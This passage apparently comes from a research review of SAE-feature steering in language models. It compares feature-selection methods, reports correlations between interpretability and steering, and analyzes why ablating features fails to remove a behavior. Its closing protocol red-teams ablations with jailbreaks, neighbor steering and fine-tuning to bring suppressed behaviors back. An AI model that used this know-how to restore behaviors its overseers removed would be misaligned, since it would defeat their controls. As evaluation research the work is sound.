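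The averages also cover only the features that passed the filter, while the other methods in AxBench were scored on every concept. The filtered SAE's lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 to 0.401) may therefore partly reflect an easier set of concepts. Filtering by output score can remove features that won't steer but doesn't produce better ones, so someone who wants to control a particular behavior may find that no feature for it passes.

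### Labels from tagged text

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) approached that problem by starting from known topics. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best matches whose tags were common enough and whose features had an output score of at least 0.001, and tuned the steering strength for each match separately.

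On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on these simpler topics than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have too.

Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features for detection didn't help at all. The discrepancy may be because AxBench scored detection by a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, and a feature for a single word can score well on that measure. Requiring a feature to fire on many tokens of a post favors features for the topic as a whole, which may be more likely to influence what the model writes about.

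Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to text that matched the topic, so some low scores in this line of work are probably the judge's mistakes. They still describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Do clearer dictionaries steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE's interpretability predicts its steering performance. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and steering performance with the AxBench score.

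The rank correlation (Kendall's coefficient) between how clear an SAE was and how well it steered was 0.298. This means that in a pair of SAEs, the clearer one also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and there was no reliable correlation among those with 160 or more.

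They then selected features in each SAE by how much turning a feature up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

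The reported improvement of 52.52% over output scores is misleading because it is the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected features (about 128% and 75%). The actual improvement over output scores is about 30%. Some of that may be luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

After this selection, the correlation between clarity and steering fell to 0.08. The first version of the study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), gives −0.069 because it compared clarity with the percentage gain from selection instead of the final score. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so neither version shows that clearer SAEs steer worse.

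These comparisons are between dictionaries, not between features in one dictionary, but they show that switching to an SAE design with clearer features does not reliably improve control. Choosing features by their measured effect helped much more.

### Features whose effects change with the prompt

Most of these scores average over prompts or use only one, so they can't show how a feature's effect varies between contexts. To study this variation, Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and treated the change in all the model's logits as a vector, one per context. If the feature works like a simple control, these vectors should point in roughly the same direction.

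They expected the answer to depend on what the feature does. "Value-like" features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. "Pointer-like" features help the model perform an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Removing a copying feature should lower the logit of whichever word is to be copied, such as "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

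Value-like features were selected using a test that changes a city's country in the model's activations without changing the city's other attributes. Pointer-like features were selected for being active on at least 90% of correctly answered prompts in four tasks: copying from a random sequence, matching words to labels, completing rules about made-up categories, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because it also depends on stored vocabulary. All the features came from three SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

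| | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data to analyze | 10,632 | 239 |
| Effects in one consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Effects on one line but with opposite signs | 14 | 0 |

(The pointer-like column counts a feature once for each task.) The effects of value-like features were more structured than these counts show. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of these features had effects confined, or nearly confined, to a few directions. Only six of the 239 pointer-like features had any such structure, including the three with a single direction.

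An average can go wrong in two ways here. Opposite effects can cancel out, as they can with patched-in loss, though exact opposition was rare. More often, the effects simply scattered, and scattering also shrinks an average. For n effects of length one with an average cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their average is

$$\|\bar v\|^2 = c + \frac{1-c}{n}$$

If 64 effects are at right angles to each other, c is 0 and their average is an eighth as long as each effect. This average makes the feature look weak and points to a mixture of tokens that may not match the feature's effect on any single prompt.

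Even so, most features may still be useful for control. A feature could reliably raise the one logit that matters and still fail the test because its effects on thousands of other tokens vary. Weakening copying in general requires varying effects, because the token to suppress is different in each prompt. A stability test should therefore measure the behavior itself, for example how often the model still copies correctly. The main lesson for steering is that a feature may promote different tokens on different prompts, while the output score uses only the tokens it promotes on one prompt.

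### Predicting steerability from nearby features

Testing every feature on many prompts takes a lot of compute, so two 2026 proposals use the angles between decoder directions to narrow the search. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest steering coefficient that raises the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. The paper predicts steerability from crowding, the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbors.

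Features whose directions were close to those of other features needed smaller pushes. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing the activation by 10 along one also moves it by 5 along the other. When neighboring features support the same behavior, their effects add up.

The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Crowding also barely predicted how much larger a coefficient an isolated feature needs, so it is useful for deciding which features to try first but not for setting the strength.

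A small coefficient isn't evidence that a feature is a good control either, because the neighbors that make a crowded feature easy to steer may also affect unrelated behavior. Khan and colleagues left side effects to later work. They discarded broken outputs (about 24% of the outputs at layer 20), such as those that repeated a token more than 15 times in a row. They calculated the refusal rate only from the remaining outputs, so a feature that often breaks the model can still look easy to steer.

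Many steering methods combine the hundred or more features whose activity differs most between examples with and without a behavior. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that some random mixtures of high- and lower-ranked features steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, only some of which rank highly. Their method takes the top-ranked features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar additions.

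Including neighbors raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was 4.5. Fluency hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured fluency from word sequences, which would detect repetition but not a loss of knowledge or reasoning.

The two proposals are compatible, since several similar features sharing a behavior would explain both results. Crowding can be computed from the SAE's weights alone, while adding neighbors requires labeled examples and a full steering test. Neither study shows whether adding neighbors harms other abilities, which matters most when the neighbors are similar but not equivalent. For instance, a feature for refusing dangerous requests may lie close to one for refusing medical questions.

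### Why removing one feature may not remove the behavior

Steering can succeed if one feature is enough to produce a behavior, but removal has to block every route to it. Ablating one feature can fail for several reasons:

- The feature may be off when the behavior occurs, for example because of absorption.
- Other features may carry the same information, especially when an SAE has split a concept. The error term may carry it too.
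- Later layers may compensate.
- The effect may be too small to change the answer, as it usually was for GPT-2's name features.

Removing a group of features works better, but how much better varies widely. Hoang and colleagues ablated sets of pointer-like features at the last token of prompts the model had answered correctly. With the TopK SAE, removing nine features for matching words to labels cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. With the ReLU SAE, removing five copying features left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the matched controls. No set brought accuracy below 17.9%.

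In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features were also among the nine features for matching words to labels. Ablating the copying features to stop the model from copying would probably also damage its ability to follow labels defined in the prompt.

### Testing whether a behavior is gone

An ablation changes the activations while the model runs but leaves its weights alone, so the behavior returns as soon as someone switches the ablation off. What matters in practice is whether anything can bring it back while the ablation is in place. A convincing test would have four parts:

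1. Collect prompts that reliably trigger the behavior in the unmodified model, including rewordings, other languages and long conversations that played no part in choosing the features. Sample many answers with the ablation on. If the behavior doesn't occur in 300 independent samples, its true rate on such prompts is probably below 1%.
2. Try to bring the behavior back with jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt, and steering along the ablated features' neighbors or a probe's direction for the behavior.
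3. Fine-tune the ablated model on a few examples of the behavior, and count how many it needs before the behavior returns. Do the same with a similar model that never showed the behavior. If the ablated model needs far fewer, most of what produced the behavior is still there.
4. Ablate matched sets of other features for comparison, and test unrelated abilities. An agent that no longer deletes files because it can no longer use any tools would pass the first part easily.
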